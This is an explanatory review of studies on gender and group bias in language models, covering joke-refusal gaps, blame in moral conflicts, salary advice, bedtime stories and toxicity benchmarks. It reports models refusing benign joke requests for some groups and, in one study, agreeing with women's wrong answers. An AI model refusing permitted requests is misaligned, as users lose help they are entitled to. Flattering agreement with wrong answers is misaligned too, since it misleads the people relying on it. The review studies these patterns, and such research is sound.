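Each refusal rate for a pair is based on 80 answers, so Claude's gap of 32.5 points means 26 more refusals out of 80. Grok's gap was five answers and could easily be chance. The differences among the first three models could be chance too, so the table doesn't show which of them was most biased. But the direction was the same across 80 differently worded requests, and the gap was statistically significant in four models. That is much better evidence than a pair of screenshots, and harmless rewording is unlikely to explain it.

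The everyday request names no speaker. The gap for that case follows from the two definitions:

RR(woman) − RR(man) = ARR + SE(woman→man) − SE(man→woman)

Kim and colleagues list speaker effects for every pair of different identities in which at least one model showed a significant effect. The list doesn't include a man joking about a woman, so naming a man as the speaker of such a joke made no significant difference in any model. Setting that effect to zero gives the last column of the table. These estimates are rough, because effects of up to about 15 points can fail to reach significance with samples this small. The gap very probably remains in Claude, GPT-4o and DeepSeek. It is less certain in Gemini, and there is no sign of one in Grok.

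The speaker effects also imply minimum refusal rates for Claude. Its refusal rate for jokes about men was 27.5 percentage points lower when the speaker was also a man than when the request named no speaker. A rate can't be negative, so Claude must have refused at least 27.5% of the requests that named no speaker. By the same reasoning, it refused at least 21% of requests for women's jokes about men and at least 54% of requests for men's jokes about women.

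### Who tells the joke and whom it is about

Swapping the two roles changes the joke's target as well as its speaker, and the target seems to matter more. For Claude, about 26 of the 32.5 points would remain if the request named no speaker. Kim and colleagues' abstract instead describes these gaps in terms of the speaker, with more refusals for jokes "told by privileged speakers." The target's greater effect is even clearer for wealth, where the study found its largest gap. Neither a wealthy person joking about a poor one nor the reverse appears on the list of significant speaker effects. Claude tended to refuse jokes about poor people, and it made little difference whether the speaker was rich or unnamed.

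The speaker matters most when the joke is about the speaker's own group. Claude and DeepSeek each refused jokes about women 20 percentage points less often when the speaker was a woman than when the request named no speaker, and GPT-4o refused them 16 points less often. For men joking about men, the drop was similar in Claude and DeepSeek but much smaller in GPT-4o. More powerful groups also benefit, as DeepSeek's refusal rate for jokes about white people fell by 42.5 points when the speaker was white.

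Some of the other speaker effects fit the idea that models are stricter with more powerful groups. Claude's refusal rate for jokes about bisexual people was 20 percentage points higher when the speaker was straight, and DeepSeek's rate for jokes about Hispanic people was 16 points higher when the speaker was white. Other effects don't fit. Naming a Muslim speaker raised Claude's refusal rate for jokes about Christians by 15 points, and naming a skinny speaker lowered Gemini's rate for jokes about fat people by 21 points. Kim and colleagues conclude that the models have internalised a ranked social hierarchy. Most of the data also fit a simpler description, that the models protected some targets more than others and refused less often when people joked about themselves.

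### Testing the numbers

Kim and colleagues report in their abstract that models refused privileged speakers' jokes "up to 67.5% more often", and they kept that wording when they published the paper in July 2026. The figure is the difference, in percentage points, between how often Claude refused jokes from wealthy and poor speakers. Read as a ratio, the wording understates the gap, because the lower rate can't exceed 32.5%, which means Claude refused the wealthy person's jokes at least three times as often.

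The figure of 67.5 overstates the study's overall results because it is the highest value for any pair in any model. The paper's main table also shows only the pair with the largest gap in each category. Of the 44 pairs of different identities, only 18 had an average gap above 20 points. Women and men were one of these pairs, with an average gap of 24.8 points across the five models.

GPT-4o judged every answer, including its own. To check for favouritism, Kim and colleagues had a second model, Llama 3 70B, judge all 61,600 answers again. The two judges agreed on about 95% of them, and the gap ran in the same direction for 42 of the 44 pairs, with gaps close to zero in the other two. A human annotator labelled 1,540 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 97%. In the *Responsible NLP Checklist* accompanying the paper, Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that they didn't report how they recruited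 or paid their annotators. Still, agreement this high makes it unlikely that the pattern came from the choice of judge. That choice can affect the size of the gap, which averaged 24.8 points between women and men with GPT-4o as judge and 30.0 with Llama.

A more serious limitation is that the results pool benign and malicious requests. Half of the requests were malicious, so those alone could produce a gap of up to 50 points, and every gap between women and men is smaller than that. A model could therefore have told harmless jokes about both genders and differed only on the cruel ones. Claude, however, refused at least three benign requests, because it refused at least 54% of men's jokes about women, or 43 of 80 requests, and only 40 of the 80 were malicious. The true number of benign refusals could be much higher.

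For some other groups, the same arithmetic gives a stronger result. On average, the four models other than Grok refused 73% of requests for a Christian's jokes about a Muslim. Even if they refused every malicious request, they must also have refused nearly half of the benign ones. This fits well with users' complaints in 2023 that ChatGPT wouldn't tell any joke about Muslims. The complaint that it joked freely about Jews fits less well, since the largest gap in the religion category arose because models protected Jews more than atheists. Only Claude's and DeepSeek's gaps were significant, however.

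The labels may add a little to the gender gap. The study puts "male" and "female" into templates such as "a joke from a [speaker] that mocks a [target]", which produces "a female" where most people would write "a woman". "A female" often sounds contemptuous in online arguments, and "a male" less so, which could make the request about a woman look more hostile. Nobody has tested this by rerunning the templates with "man" and "woman".

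Outside humour, women don't seem to get special protection. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested several models with harmful requests that named a social group. Among gender groups, every model complied most often when the request named men or women, and all except GPT-4o complied least often when it named transgender women or transgender men. Among religious groups, the models refused most often when the request named Jews or Muslims. The word "woman" is therefore probably not a strong trigger for refusal by itself, and the gap for jokes may depend on something about jokes.

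The jokes that Kim and colleagues collected for their later tasks suggest a possible reason. From 10,000 jokes, most likely similar to those in models' training data, they selected 737 that demean exactly one social group. Of these, 72 were about women and 21 about men. They had also wanted jokes about white people and rich people but found too few. A similar imbalance in developers' examples of requests to refuse could lead models to refuse requests for a "joke about a woman", though this is untested.

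All five models are out of date, but *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that newer ones can still react to the name of a group. It compared neutral prompts in English and Swahili. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the English prompts, including 17.8% of those about a "Black person", and none of the Swahili ones. Google's Gemini refused none in either language. The prompts didn't ask for jokes, so these results don't show whether the gap between women and men persists. Since the prompts had the same meaning in both languages, GPT-5.2 was probably reacting to particular English words.

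### The same joke from a different speaker

In two further tasks, Kim and colleagues kept the joke fixed and changed only the people. In the second task, one person says a joke to another, and the model classifies the speaker's intent as benign, malicious or uncertain. For one set of 400 jokes that mention no social group, the models called the intent malicious 46.2% of the time when an able-bodied person was speaking to a physically disabled one, and 21.4% of the time when the roles were reversed. The figures were 51.5% for a wealthy person speaking to a poor one and 31.2% for the reverse.

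The difference grew when the joke was about a third group. The models called a joke about Chinese people malicious 73.1% of the time when a white person told it to a black person, and 44.3% of the time when the black person told it to the white person. They rarely chose "uncertain", although a single line of dialogue gives little evidence of the speaker's motives.

Gender made much less difference. In a smaller follow-up with 100 jokes, Claude and GPT-4o judged speakers and listeners described by gender together with race or wealth. When the two people differed only in gender, neither model showed a significant difference. Over all the pairs that combined race with gender, Claude judged men malicious 5.0 points more often than women, and white speakers malicious 14.7 points more often than black speakers. So the models' reluctance to write a man's joke about a woman probably doesn't come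 from a general tendency to judge men's jokes hostile. The speaker effects also suggest that the target matters more than the man telling the joke.

The third task has the model play the listener and write a reply. GPT-4o then scores how well the listener took the joke, from 1 for outright rejection to 5 for a fully positive reaction. When the joke was about the listener's own gender, Claude's replies averaged 1.9 for women hearing it from men and 3.0 for men hearing it from women. GPT-4o's replies averaged 3.9 and 4.5. The gap was similar when the joke wasn't about the listener's gender. The simulated listeners were generally most forgiving among friends and least forgiving when a subordinate joked with a boss.

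Grok had the smallest gender gap in refusals but the second largest in simulated reactions (3.8 for women and 4.7 for men). It seems to have learned from its training data to predict that women will mind such jokes more, but it didn't refuse to write them. That would mean that safety training turns this prediction into a refusal, which Kim and colleagues hoped a comparison with Grok might reveal. The comparison is loose, because they used a faster version of Grok in the later tasks. Grok did, however, have a significant gap of 25 points between black and white people in the first task.

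### Should it matter whom a joke targets?

Comedians distinguish "punching up", or mocking people with more power, from "punching down", or mocking people with less. On average, the models in this study allowed punching up more readily than punching down. People disagree about whether a fair chatbot should do this.

Kim and colleagues want models to apply the same standard when writing jokes, regardless of who is joking about whom. A malicious joke by a gay person about straight people and a malicious joke by a straight person about gay people "should both be refused", and a model shouldn't block a benign joke just because it mentions a group. They reject identical treatment when models judge intentions or predict reactions, because the same words can mean different things depending on who says them to whom. For example, a model may be right to predict that a woman will enjoy a sexist joke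 less than a man would. In those tasks, they object to confidence without evidence, and would like models to answer "uncertain" more often or ask for context.

The argument for a double standard is that a cruel joke about women does harm by adding to a longer history of mistreatment. Audiences also care about who tells the joke. *Was that joke funny or offensive*, an article in The Conversation by researchers describing their own experiments, reports that participants were more receptive to jokes about gender, race and sexual orientation when the joke-teller belonged to the targeted group.

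But that finding only supports giving women more freedom to joke about women, which most of the models did. A woman joking about men doesn't belong to the group she is mocking, so the finding doesn't justify treating her differently from a man joking about women.

A double standard also requires a chatbot to rank groups by power, and the rankings can be dubious. The four models other than Grok refused 71% of an American's jokes about a Chinese person and 41% of a Chinese person's jokes about an American. Christians outnumber Muslims in the United States but are a tiny minority in Yemen, and users rarely say where the joke will be told. A user can also type "I am a woman" when it isn't true. Kim and colleagues add that leniency can be condescending. On average, the models' refusal rate was about 15 percentage points lower when the speaker was blind or a janitor, which the researchers see as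 treating such people as inherently weak.

The ranking is less arbitrary for gender than for nationality, so the argument from harm is stronger for gender. But that argument doesn't justify refusing benign requests. Reporting separate refusal rates for benign and other requests would therefore show how much of the gender gap is a fault whether or not one accepts the argument.

### Stereotypes in the jokes that models do write

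A model can also treat groups unequally in the jokes it agrees to write, and refusal rates don't capture that. Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement Undermines Safety*, gave six openly downloadable models the openings of jokes and asked for punchlines. They started with about 540,000 jokes from Reddit and kept those that a classifier labelled as stereotypical. Then they cut off the punchlines and removed any opening that itself contained a stereotype. This left 10,000 openings, and each model completed each one five times.

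A classifier labelled 54.9% of the completed jokes as stereotypical, and a language model used as a judge labelled 57.8% that way. When Dogra and colleagues told the models to imitate a famous comedian, the classifier's figure rose to 59.1%. These shares are surely higher than a user would see after just asking for a joke, because every opening came from a joke that originally ended in a stereotype. But they show that models will supply a stereotype themselves when an opening leaves room for one.

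Dogra and colleagues also tested whether stereotypes raise a joke's funniness score. They trained a scoring model on Reddit users' votes and used it to pick the funniest of each model's five punchlines. The average score was 0.834 for jokes without a stereotype, 0.869 for those with subtle stereotypes and 0.891 for those with strong ones. A developer who used a score like this to train a model to be funny would unintentionally push it toward stereotypes. However, the score reflects the taste of one joke forum, so the bias may be specific to that forum.

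For one of the models, OLMo-2 13B, the scores are broken down by type of stereotype. Jokes with gender stereotypes scored highest, at 0.780. Jokes that mentioned a group without stereotyping it scored 0.746, and jokes with racial stereotypes scored lowest, at 0.612. So in this model, not all types of stereotype were funnier, and gender stereotypes had only a small advantage. The breakdown doesn't separate stereotypes about women from those about men.

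Human ratings point in the same direction, but the evidence is weak. Dogra and colleagues reused an earlier set of satirical headlines that models had written and people had rated. Among GPT-4's headlines, 8 of the 39 funny ones (20.5%) contained stereotypes, compared with 5 of the 55 unfunny ones (9.1%), which is too few to rule out chance. The same automatic rater also labelled about 82% of the original, serious news headlines as toxic, so its toxicity figures for the satire aren't very reliable.

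Asking for an inoffensive joke helps only partly. When Dogra and colleagues added the instruction to complete the joke "without being offensive", the share of stereotypical jokes fell from 60.9% to 51.6% in OLMo-2 13B and from 60.9% to 43.9% in a small Mistral model. Toxicity fell by no more than two points in either model.

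## Experiments that swap gender in stories, advice and moral judgments

Outside jokes, gender gaps sometimes disadvantage men and sometimes women. Models blame men more than women for the same misconduct, much as they were more likely to write jokes about men. But they suggest lower salaries to women than to men, and they use fewer words about ability and assertiveness in bedtime stories for daughters than in stories for sons.

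### The same misconduct by a man and a woman

*Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested moral judgment with GAMA-Bench, a set of 1,298 conflicts in which one person clearly treats another unreasonably. Some are between romantic partners and involve money, privacy, emotional blackmail, minor violence or a partner's career. The others are between coworkers or strangers and include false accusations and quarrels over who should give way.

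Language models first wrote each conflict with placeholders for the wrongdoer and the victim. Other models removed drafts that hinted at gender or seemed unrealistic, and a model then retold the rest in the first person, with the wrongdoer as narrator. The last step added gender. For coworkers and strangers, the two versions differ only in whether they begin "I am a man" or "I am a woman". For couples, the partner's gender changes too, so the man has a girlfriend and the woman has a boyfriend. Because the narrator is both the user and the wrongdoer, the results can't separate the effect of the user's gender from the effect of the wrongdoer's gender.

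In one pair, a truck driver with an oversized load meets a car on a narrow cliff road. The car may have reached the passing place first. The trucker pretends to be shaking too badly to reverse, asks whether the other driver wants blood on their hands, and gets them to back up. Kimi 2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, told the female trucker that this was "a masterclass in de-escalation under pressure". It added that a woman alone in a huge truck would trigger people's protective instincts. It told the male trucker that "the manipulation is a problem" and that he could have been liable for fraud or negligence if there had been an accident.

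The judge model, Gemini 3 Pro, then scored each answer on six measures. The table gives the average gap across ten models: GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, two versions of Gemini and six Chinese models. A positive number means the measure was higher for men.

| Measure | Couples | Coworkers and strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Punitive words per answer | +3.3 | +1.2 |
| Sympathetic words per answer | −1.3 | −0.9 |
| How serious the answer makes the problem (1 to 5) | +0.40 | +0.04 |
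| Share of the answer that sympathises with the wrongdoer | −9 points | −4 points |
| Share of the answer that lectures the wrongdoer | +14 points | +9 points |
| Share of answers that put all the blame on the wrongdoer | +23 points | +6 points |

Every model put all the blame on men more often than on women, both in conflicts within couples and in those between coworkers or strangers. For couples, the gap ranged from 7.5 percentage points in Kimi to 37.4 in ByteDance's Doubao, which fully blamed 76.7% of the men and 39.3% of the women. GPT-5.4's gap was 22.3 points for couples but only 2.6 for coworkers and strangers.

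The trucker example is therefore much more dramatic than the typical result. In conflicts between coworkers or strangers, Kimi fully blamed 84.3% of men and 82.5% of women, so it rarely congratulated a woman on behaviour it condemned in a man. Each model answered each prompt only once, so chance could explain some of the contrast in any single pair, and the averages are more reliable. When GPT-5.4 replaced Gemini as judge, the gap was in the same direction in 97.5% of 120 comparisons. Three human readers, who weren't told the wrongdoer's gender, compared 200 pairs of answers, and their majority view matched Gemini's 76% to 83% of the time, depending on the measure.

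The gap may be much bigger for couples because the victim's gender changed as well. A model might react to a woman being harmed as much as to a man doing the harm. Same-sex couples would have separated the two effects, but the benchmark has none.

The gap in full blame was 19 points for minor violence and 26 for invasions of privacy, where physical strength hardly matters. This doesn't fit another possible defence of the gap, that a man's violence towards his partner is usually more dangerous than a woman's, which would justify a large gap for violence and a small one elsewhere.

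The men didn't necessarily get worse answers, though. All the narrators were in the wrong, so a blunt answer may be more useful. When a woman controls her boyfriend's money, a reply that sympathizes with her insecurity is kind to her but bad for him.

Si and colleagues compared versions of Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba, to see whether size, assistant training or extended reasoning affected the gap, but they didn't test any way of reducing it. Among versions with 4 billion parameters, the gap in full blame for couples grew from 7.5 points in the base model to 25.6 in a version with assistant training and 38.4 in one that also reasons at length before answering. For coworkers and strangers, however, the same three versions had gaps of 9.9, 12.9 and 6.7 points, so assistant training can't be the whole explanation. The base model's scores are less trustworthy, because a base model may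 continue the narrator's story instead of judging it.

### Harm to women and men

Fulgu and Capraro (2024), in *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, had already found a similar asymmetry in older OpenAI models. They asked GPT-4 to rate, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), whether it would be acceptable to harm someone to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The user's gender was unknown, and only the gender named in the prompt changed.

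GPT-4 gave harassing a woman the lowest possible acceptability score all 50 times. It rated both harassing a man (3.34 on average) and sacrificing a person's life (3.61) as more acceptable. The gap between women and men was larger for abuse, at 1 for a woman and 4.2 for a man. For torture, the averages were 4.25 for a woman and 4.74 for a man, a difference that could be due to chance.

Fulgu and Capraro argue that a general protectiveness towards women would have shown up for torture too. Harassment and abuse of women, unlike torture, are central to public debate about gender, so they suspect that human feedback during assistant training taught GPT-4 to condemn those acts.

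Their last experiment fits this explanation less well. A bomb disposal expert can disarm a bomb only by kidnapping an innocent person and using violence to cause extreme stress, which is close to torture. The genders of both people varied, with 20 answers for each combination. The average approval scores, two of which follow from the differences that Fulgu and Capraro report, were:

| Person using violence | Male victim | Female victim |
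|---|---|---|
| Woman | 6.40 | 3.10 |
| Man | 3.85 | 1.75 |

The victim's gender and the expert's gender both affected approval. Changing the victim from a man to a woman lowered approval by 2.1 points when the expert was a man and by 3.3 points when the expert was a woman. Changing the expert from a woman to a man lowered it by 1.35 to 2.55 points. GAMA-Bench doesn't separate the effects of each person's gender for couples, but these results make it more plausible that the victim's gender contributes to the gap there.

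The bias disappeared when Fulgu and Capraro asked GPT-4 directly to rank the acts by how wrong they were. GPT-4 ranked killing or torture first and harassment last, and did not distinguish by gender. A model given both versions together can easily treat them alike, so researchers put matched prompts in separate conversations.

### Who wrote "I love playing fotbal"?

The same paper tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o with misspelled sentences like those of a young child. The models had to imagine a writer for each sentence and give a name, age and gender. There were 20 pairs, such as a favourite colour of pink or blue, and each model answered ten times per sentence. Three pairs stated the writer's gender outright. Fulgu and Capraro scored a girl as 1, a boy as 0 and a non-binary child as 0.5, and measured how far the answers departed from the stereotype:

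index = average of |stereotypical answer − model's answer|

An index of 0 means the model always followed the stereotype, and 1 means it always did the opposite. For feminine sentences, the index was 0.05 or less in all three models. For masculine sentences, it was 0.54 in GPT-3.5, 0.31 in GPT-4 and 0.25 in GPT-4o. So GPT-3.5 attributed about half of the masculine sentences to girls, while the later models attributed most of them to boys. GPT-3.5 attributed "I love playing fotbal!" to a girl all ten times.

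GPT-3.5 even chose a girl nine times out of ten for a child who drew a self-portrait as a boy. When asked why, it often mentioned diversity. This may be overcorrection, but the test had no neutral sentences, so it is hard to tell whether the model puts girls specifically in boys' roles or tends to invent girls in general.

These models are no longer current. In *Efforts to make AI inclusive accidentally create bizarre new gender biases*, Dolan (2026) quotes Capraro as saying that the paper doesn't claim "today's models necessarily behave in exactly the same way".

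### Stories for daughters and sons

Early research on fiction written by language models mostly found traditional gender stereotypes. *Neutrality Bites* (2026), a study of AI-generated animal stories, describes earlier work in which GPT-3 portrayed female characters mainly through their looks and associated male characters with power. It also cites a study in which models from Microsoft and OpenAI often avoided giving an ambiguous character a gender. Avoiding gender removes one kind of stereotype, but it doesn't help when the request mentions a boy or a girl.

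For *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) had 16 models write short bedtime stories for a daughter or a son and analysed 62,873 of them. The prompts gave the gender of the child listening, which the main character did not have to share. They varied the user's gender separately by making the storyteller a mother or father, a grandmother or grandfather, and so on. The prompts also named one of 35 countries as the family's origin.

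The researchers counted words from published lists. Words about agency, meaning action and achievement, appeared 34.9 times per 1,000 words in stories for sons and 32.1 times in stories for daughters. Words about communion, meaning care and connection, appeared 46.0 times per 1,000 words in stories for sons and 49.3 times in stories for daughters. After adjustment for the model, country and storyteller, agency words were 8.5% more common in stories for sons, and communion words were 6.7% less common. The differences were larger for narrower categories, with assertiveness words 18.9% more common in stories for sons and sociability words 14.4% less common.

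In a story of 150 words, this amounts to about 0.4 more agency words and 0.5 fewer communion words for a son. No parent would notice that in one story, but the pooled results ran the same way for all 35 countries and all 12 storytellers. All 15 models with enough usable stories also leaned towards agency for sons, though Mistral 7B's lean was too small to be sure of. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, with a ratio of agency words to communion words about 49% higher for sons, compared with 16% for all the models together.

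The storyteller's gender had little effect on either gap. The main exception was sociability, where the difference between daughters and sons was somewhat larger when a man told the story.

Because word counts can mislead, Muthukumarana and colleagues checked theirs by having three people compare 50 pairs of stories. The readers' judgments agreed fairly well with the counts for communion (a correlation of 0.67), but for agency the correlation was only 0.25 and could be zero. The stories for daughters probably come across as warmer on average, but there is little evidence that readers find the stories for sons more assertive.

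### Salary advice

A gender gap in salary advice can be measured in dollars, without a word list. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) used prompts in which users said who they were and asked what salary to request for a job in Denver. The prompts covered junior and senior posts in five fields, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o Mini, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen 2.5 Plus each answered every version 30 times. The models often suggested substantially lower salaries to women than to men with the same job title.

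In the paper's main statistic, 111 of 400 comparisons between groups (27.8%) showed a significant difference, where chance alone would produce about 20 at the usual threshold. Only 40 of the 400 compared women with men. The rest compared ethnic groups, or migrants with refugees and expatriates. The figure therefore shows that models adjust salaries to the user's identity, but it doesn't measure how often they disadvantage women. The same is true of the most extreme test, in which a "male Asian expatriate" got significantly more than a "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 cases.

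In another experiment in the same paper, users stated their gender and asked whether their answer to a multiple-choice question was right. Wherever the results for men and women differed significantly, the model accepted women's answers more often, even when they were wrong. Sorokovikova and colleagues suspect that assistant training made the models more likely to agree with people from groups that often face stereotypes. The benefit to women is doubtful, since a student who is told that a wrong answer is right doesn't learn the correct one.

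Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, show that the salary gap persists in newer models. In their first study, with 6,000 open-ended requests, users stated their gender, and men got recommendations that averaged $2,408 higher. The second study used 80,000 requests and signalled gender through a candidate's first name and pronouns, which makes it closer to a test of named gender. All four models suggested more for men:

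- Llama 3.3 70B had the smallest gap, at $1,594.
- Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest, at $15,915.
- GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell in between.

The average was $5,820, but with such a wide range it depends heavily on which models are included.

The models also ranked 25 things a candidate might negotiate for, placing remote work and parental leave higher for women, and stock options and relocation assistance higher for men. Born and colleagues asked 500 American adults how strongly each item suggested a breadwinner or a caregiver. These ratings correlated strongly with the models' gender differences, with a magnitude of 0.71.

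One defence is that the models are predicting real preferences, since women may on average care more about flexibility. Born and colleagues reply that applying a group average to someone who hasn't stated their own preferences is discrimination even if the average is accurate. The defence is also weaker for salary than for parental leave, because few people of either gender would prefer less money for the same job.

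*Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (2024) compared requests from an employee with requests from an employer, and GPT-4o's figures differed by about $22,000 on average. A model should probably advise the two sides of a negotiation differently. A gender gap of $2,000 is small compared with that difference, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's gap is not, though the jobs and prompts weren't the same.

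### Writing in a style associated with women

A user's wording can suggest their gender even if they don't state it. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, had GPT-4 rewrite 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in two styles. The style associated with women had more hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), expressive adjectives and uses of "we". The style associated with men was more direct. For example, a request for a visa letter included "Could you possibly help us out" in the first style and "Write a cover letter" in the second.

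Four older models, including GPT-4, generally gave plainer answers to prompts in the style associated with women, most clearly for emails. GPT-4's answers to these prompts were also less formal. On a formality scale based on parts of speech, its emails scored 60.2 with that style and 63.1 with the other. In a follow-up test, the reading level of emails and job applications differed by about 0.4 of a school grade. Van Koevering and Field also describe the answers as shorter, but only GPT-4's emails were clearly so.

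It's unclear whether this disadvantages anyone, because a plainer email is often better. GPT-4 judged 105 pairs of job-related documents and mostly couldn't tell which writer seemed more competent. When it did choose, it picked the answer to the prompt written in the style associated with men 25 times and the other answer 11 times.

The rewrites may also exaggerate the effect, since few people put that many hedges into one request. On a five-point scale of realism, human raters gave the style associated with men 4.33 and the style associated with women only 3.35. Not every woman writes this way, and a man who hedges would get the same plainer letter. *Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review* (2026) reviews research that finds real gender differences in language, but these differences depend on context.

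The requests in the style associated with women were at least seven times as polite as the others, yet GPT-4's answers were no more polite. This is weak evidence against the idea that models automatically return courtesy, since the answers were mostly letters to other people. Telling the model to sign off with a man's or a woman's name also had no measurable effect. Names did change salary advice in Born and colleagues' study, so a null result for names on one task doesn't show that names have no effect on another. The same caution applies to OpenAI's study of users' names.

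### Why the gaps run in different directions

The salary and story results look like stereotypes that models absorbed from human text, in which women earn less, men provide for families and girls are kind. GPT-3.5's female footballers look like an overcorrection for such stereotypes.

The difference probably arises because assistant training mostly corrects what people recognise as a problem. A request for a joke about women, or a question about harassing one, looks like a test of sexism, so human raters probably rewarded caution. A salary of $120,000 doesn't look sexist unless you can also see the figure a man would have got. This is an inference, because neither Born and colleagues nor Muthukumarana and colleagues could trace the gaps they found to a stage of training.

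It would explain how one model can favor women on one task and men on another. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused men's jokes about women far more often than women's jokes about men, but it also suggested lower salaries to women. GPT-5.4 was harsher on men in GAMA-Bench, while the smaller GPT-5.4 mini set lower salary targets for women. An average score across such tasks could be near zero even for a model that treats men and women differently on every one.

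Some of what looks like overcorrection may be an old stereotype. Under the stereotype that men act while women care and need care, men earn more but also deserve more blame, and women get parental leave but also sympathy when they behave badly. That would explain most of the GAMA-Bench results without any overcorrection, as well as the gap that Qwen3's base model already had between male and female coworkers and strangers. It can't explain the results for the female footballers, or why Qwen3's gap for couples more than tripled with assistant training. Running the salary and story prompts on both a base model and its assistant version would help show how much each stage of training contributes.

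## Experiments that ask a model to continue toxic text

To study hostility, researchers vary how toxic the input is instead of whom it names. In the most widely used test, the model gets the first half of a sentence from the web and writes the rest, rather than replying in a conversation.

### Half a sentence from the web

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built the set of prompts that most later studies reuse. They took sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and scored them from 0 to 1 with Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit. Because toxic sentences are rare online, they drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale, for 100,000 in all. Then they cut each sentence in half. The first half, about 12 tokens long, became the prompt, and the second half was the human writer's continuation. About 22,000 prompts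 scored 0.5 or higher and count as toxic, while the other 77,000 count as non-toxic.

Each model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for every prompt, and the classifier scored them. Gehman and colleagues used two measures. *Expected maximum toxicity* is the highest of a prompt's 25 scores, averaged over all prompts. *Toxicity probability* is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scored 0.5 or higher.

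Both measures describe the worst of 25 attempts, which can make a rare event look common. If each continuation has a 2% chance of being toxic, then

P(at least one toxic in 25) = 1 − 0.98²⁵ ≈ 0.40

Someone who reads a single continuation will see toxic text one time in 50, but the toxicity probability is 40%.

The five models in the study date from 2018 to 2020, and none was trained to act as an assistant. CTRL appears twice because the study ran it with two different tags, each of which sets the kind of text it imitates.

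| Model | Expected maximum, toxic prompts | Expected maximum, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 90% | 60% |
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 88% | 48% |
| GPT-3 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 87% | 50% |
| CTRL, tagged as web text | 0.73 | 0.52 | 85% | 50% |
| CTRL, tagged as Wikipedia | 0.71 | 0.49 | 82% | 44% |

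With no prompt, CTRL produced much less toxic text under the Wikipedia tag than the other models. Given a toxic prompt, its output was nearly as toxic as theirs, so a dozen tokens of toxic text mostly cancelled the effect of the tag.

The high figures for non-toxic prompts need two corrections, one of which concerns the 25 attempts at each prompt. In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026), GPT-2 wrote just one continuation per non-toxic prompt, and about 4.2% were toxic. If every prompt carried that same risk, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts would be 66%. Gehman and colleagues found 48%. The two studies used different numbers of prompts and probably different versions of the classifier, but the figure is most likely lower because a minority of prompts carry most of the risk.

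*Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) shows this concentration directly. The researchers ran the first 1,000 prompts from the dataset 100 times each on a LLaMA and an OLMo model and scored the output with a different classifier. Most prompts never produced toxic text, and OLMo's overall rate was 0.6%. But one fragment, which broke off after "band of merry Trump-", led LLaMA to write something toxic 27 times out of 100, and OLMo three times. Hiding a single word was often enough to remove the effect. For a prompt about the website Breitbart and the Confederate flag, LLaMA's count fell from 9 in 100 to zero when the researchers hid the inoffensive word "Under". Some of that fall is probably luck, because they had picked the prompts with the highest counts.

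At least 28,000 of the "non-toxic" prompts must be the clean openings of toxic sentences, because half of the 100,000 sentences scored at least 0.5 as a whole but only 22,000 of the prompts did. Gehman and colleagues noticed that the harmless-looking prompts that led every model to write toxic text often contained an opening quotation mark or broke off after words like "full of". These fragments lead up to an insult, and a good model of web text will supply one. GPT-2's toxicity probability was 33% with no prompt and 48% with the "non-toxic" prompts.

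### The human halves don't match

In the original sentences, the toxicity of the first half was barely correlated with that of the second. Gehman and colleagues found a correlation of −0.08, where 1 is a perfect match, 0 is no straight-line relation and −1 is a perfect opposite. The toxic words were usually in only one half.

In 2021 Google tested one of its large base models on 10,000 of the prompts, again with 25 continuations each. The toxicity of the model's continuations closely tracked that of the prompts, while the human continuations became slightly less toxic as the prompts became more toxic. Google's researchers thought the model was following its prompt too strongly, for example by repeating phrases from it.

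So the models didn't copy their habit from these 100,000 sentences. It's tempting to conclude that they didn't learn it from human text at all, but the way Gehman and colleagues chose the sentences rules that out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 ordinary web sentences divide as follows:

- 970 have two clean halves.
- 15 are toxic only in the second half.
- 10 are toxic only in the first half.
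- 5 are toxic in both halves.

The second half is toxic in 5 of 15 cases (33%) after a toxic first half, but in only 15 of 985 (1.5%) after a clean one. A model trained on this text should learn that toxicity predicts more toxicity. A half-toxic test set, like the one Gehman and colleagues built, could be made by keeping all 30 toxic sentences and only 30 of the clean ones. In that set, the second half is toxic in 5 of 15 cases after a toxic first half and 15 of 45 after a clean one, which is 33% for both. The test set therefore shows no link between the toxicity of the two halves, although the link is strong in the text the model learned from.

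The correlation of −0.08 is therefore little evidence for or against the explanation that hostile text follows hostile text in the training data. The models' behaviour fits that explanation rather well. The reciprocity principle isn't needed to explain it, because these prompts are fragments of web pages and don't direct any insult at the model that it could return.

### Larger models follow the prompt more closely

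If models learn this pattern from text, better models of text should show it more strongly. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) tested this on DeepMind's Gopher models, which range from 44 million to 280 billion parameters. Larger models matched the prompt's toxicity more closely, but the effect levelled off at about 7 billion parameters. Without a prompt, toxicity was low at every size and slightly below that of the training data.

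This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier results, in which GPT-3 did no worse than GPT-2 despite having more than a thousand times as many parameters. Those two models learned from different data, and at least one of 25 attempts was toxic for nearly nine prompts in ten, which left little room for a difference between them.

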